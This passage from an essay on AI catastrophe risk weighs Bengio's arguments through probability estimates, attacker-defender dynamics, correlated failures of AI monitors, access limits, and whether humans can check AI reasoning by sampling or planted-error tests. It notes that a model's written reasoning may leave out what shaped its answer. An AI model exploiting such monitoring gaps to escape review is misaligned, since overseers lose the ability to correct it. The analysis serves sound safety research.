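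- *D*: that people can protect themselves anyway, with existing defences

The probability of a catastrophe is then approximately

*A* × (1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)) × (1 − *D*)

If all four probabilities are 50%, the result is about 19%. If better defences raise *D* to 90%, the result falls to just under 4%. Bengio's wording of *D* covers only existing defences, so his formula leaves out the AI defenders the critics have in mind. He accepts that these defenders could help a great deal, but he would not rely on them alone.

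#### Who gets there first

Bengio worries most about a sudden jump. A developer might find a better algorithm, apply it at the scale of today's largest training runs and produce a system that would, for a while, be far more capable than any other.

The reply is much stronger if progress is gradual. METR estimates that time horizons double every 131 days. At that rate, defenders whose systems were 131 days behind would have half the attacker's time horizon, and they might make up for that with more copies. If the attacker's systems instead jumped ahead by five doublings, the defenders would have about 3% of the attacker's time horizon.

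#### Whether the defenders are reliable

People could use AI for defence only if they trusted it. As Bengio writes, they would probably need safe AI before they could use it against unsafe AI. Using many copies of one model doesn't solve this problem. If ten independently designed monitors each miss one attack in ten, all ten will miss about one attack in ten billion. If the monitors are identical copies, they may all miss the same one in ten. Systems from different companies would fall in between, since they learn from much of the same text.

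#### Whether attack is easier than defence

An attacker and a defender with equally capable AIs may not be evenly matched. Suppose a program has a hundred serious flaws and the defender's AI repairs 95 of them. If the attacker has a 50% chance of finding each of the remaining five, the chance of finding at least one is 97%. Repairing four more would lower it to 50%, and repairing the last would lower it to zero. Defenders can see their own code and test it before release, so a sufficiently thorough AI might eventually give them the advantage. But programmers keep adding code, and many owners take months to install repairs.

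Biological defence is harder to speed up. An AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. An attacker would also need time for laboratory work, but could do that work before anyone knew there was a threat.

It may also take more ability to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. Suppose that, on some scale of combined ability, causing one takes 200 and preventing one takes 300. People would then be in danger while AI was between 200 and 300, even if attackers and defenders always had equally good systems. The danger would fall once AI passed 300, so no single threshold would separate safe systems from dangerous ones.

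#### How many people have access

Limiting access could reduce the risk during such a period. If a thousand companies each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing a system catastrophically, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63%, compared with 0.1% for a single company. But if only one company had the system, no one else could use it for defence. Bengio proposes restricting only superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe, and putting the most powerful ones under international organisations instead of a single company or country.

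### The case for a line at superintelligence

A fast system of familiar intelligence could be very dangerous, but people could in principle read a record of its reasoning at their own pace and check it. Forty reviewers could split up the assistant's afternoon of work and check it in four hours, if reading the reasoning took as long as it would take the analyst to do it.

With many copies, reviewers would have to rely on samples. If 1% of a system's steps were harmful, a random sample of 300 would include at least one 95% of the time. If only one step in a million were harmful, the same sample would include one about 0.03% of the time. More reviewers would improve the odds, and so would software that picked out suspicious steps.

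These methods all depend on a reviewer recognising a harmful step. If a quality superintelligence reasoned in ways that no person could follow, a reviewer might examine a harmful step and still approve it. Slower playback and more reviewers would not help. The best argument for a separate threshold at superintelligence is that beyond it people might be unable to check a system, however much time they had. Even if Deutsch is right that people could eventually understand such a system, it could act long before they did.

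People can sometimes check a result without following how a machine reached it. The proof checker Lean verified GPT-6 Astra's proofs about Erdős's conjectures without anyone having to understand them. But no such program can certify that a plan for reorganising a power grid or a bank will do no harm, because nobody can write down exact rules for what counts as harm.

People may also lose the ability to check a system's reasoning well before it becomes superintelligent. When GPT-6 Astra does a task without writing out any reasoning, reviewers can read only its answer. Even a model's written reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer.

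Evaluators could test for this loss without first agreeing on what superintelligence is. They could give qualified reviewers a mix of sound work and work with serious planted errors, along with their usual time and tools. If the reviewers did no better than chance at telling the two apart, they could not safely oversee that kind of work, whatever the system scored on other tests. But evaluators could plant only errors they understood, so reviewers might pass the test and still miss a kind of error no person had thought of.
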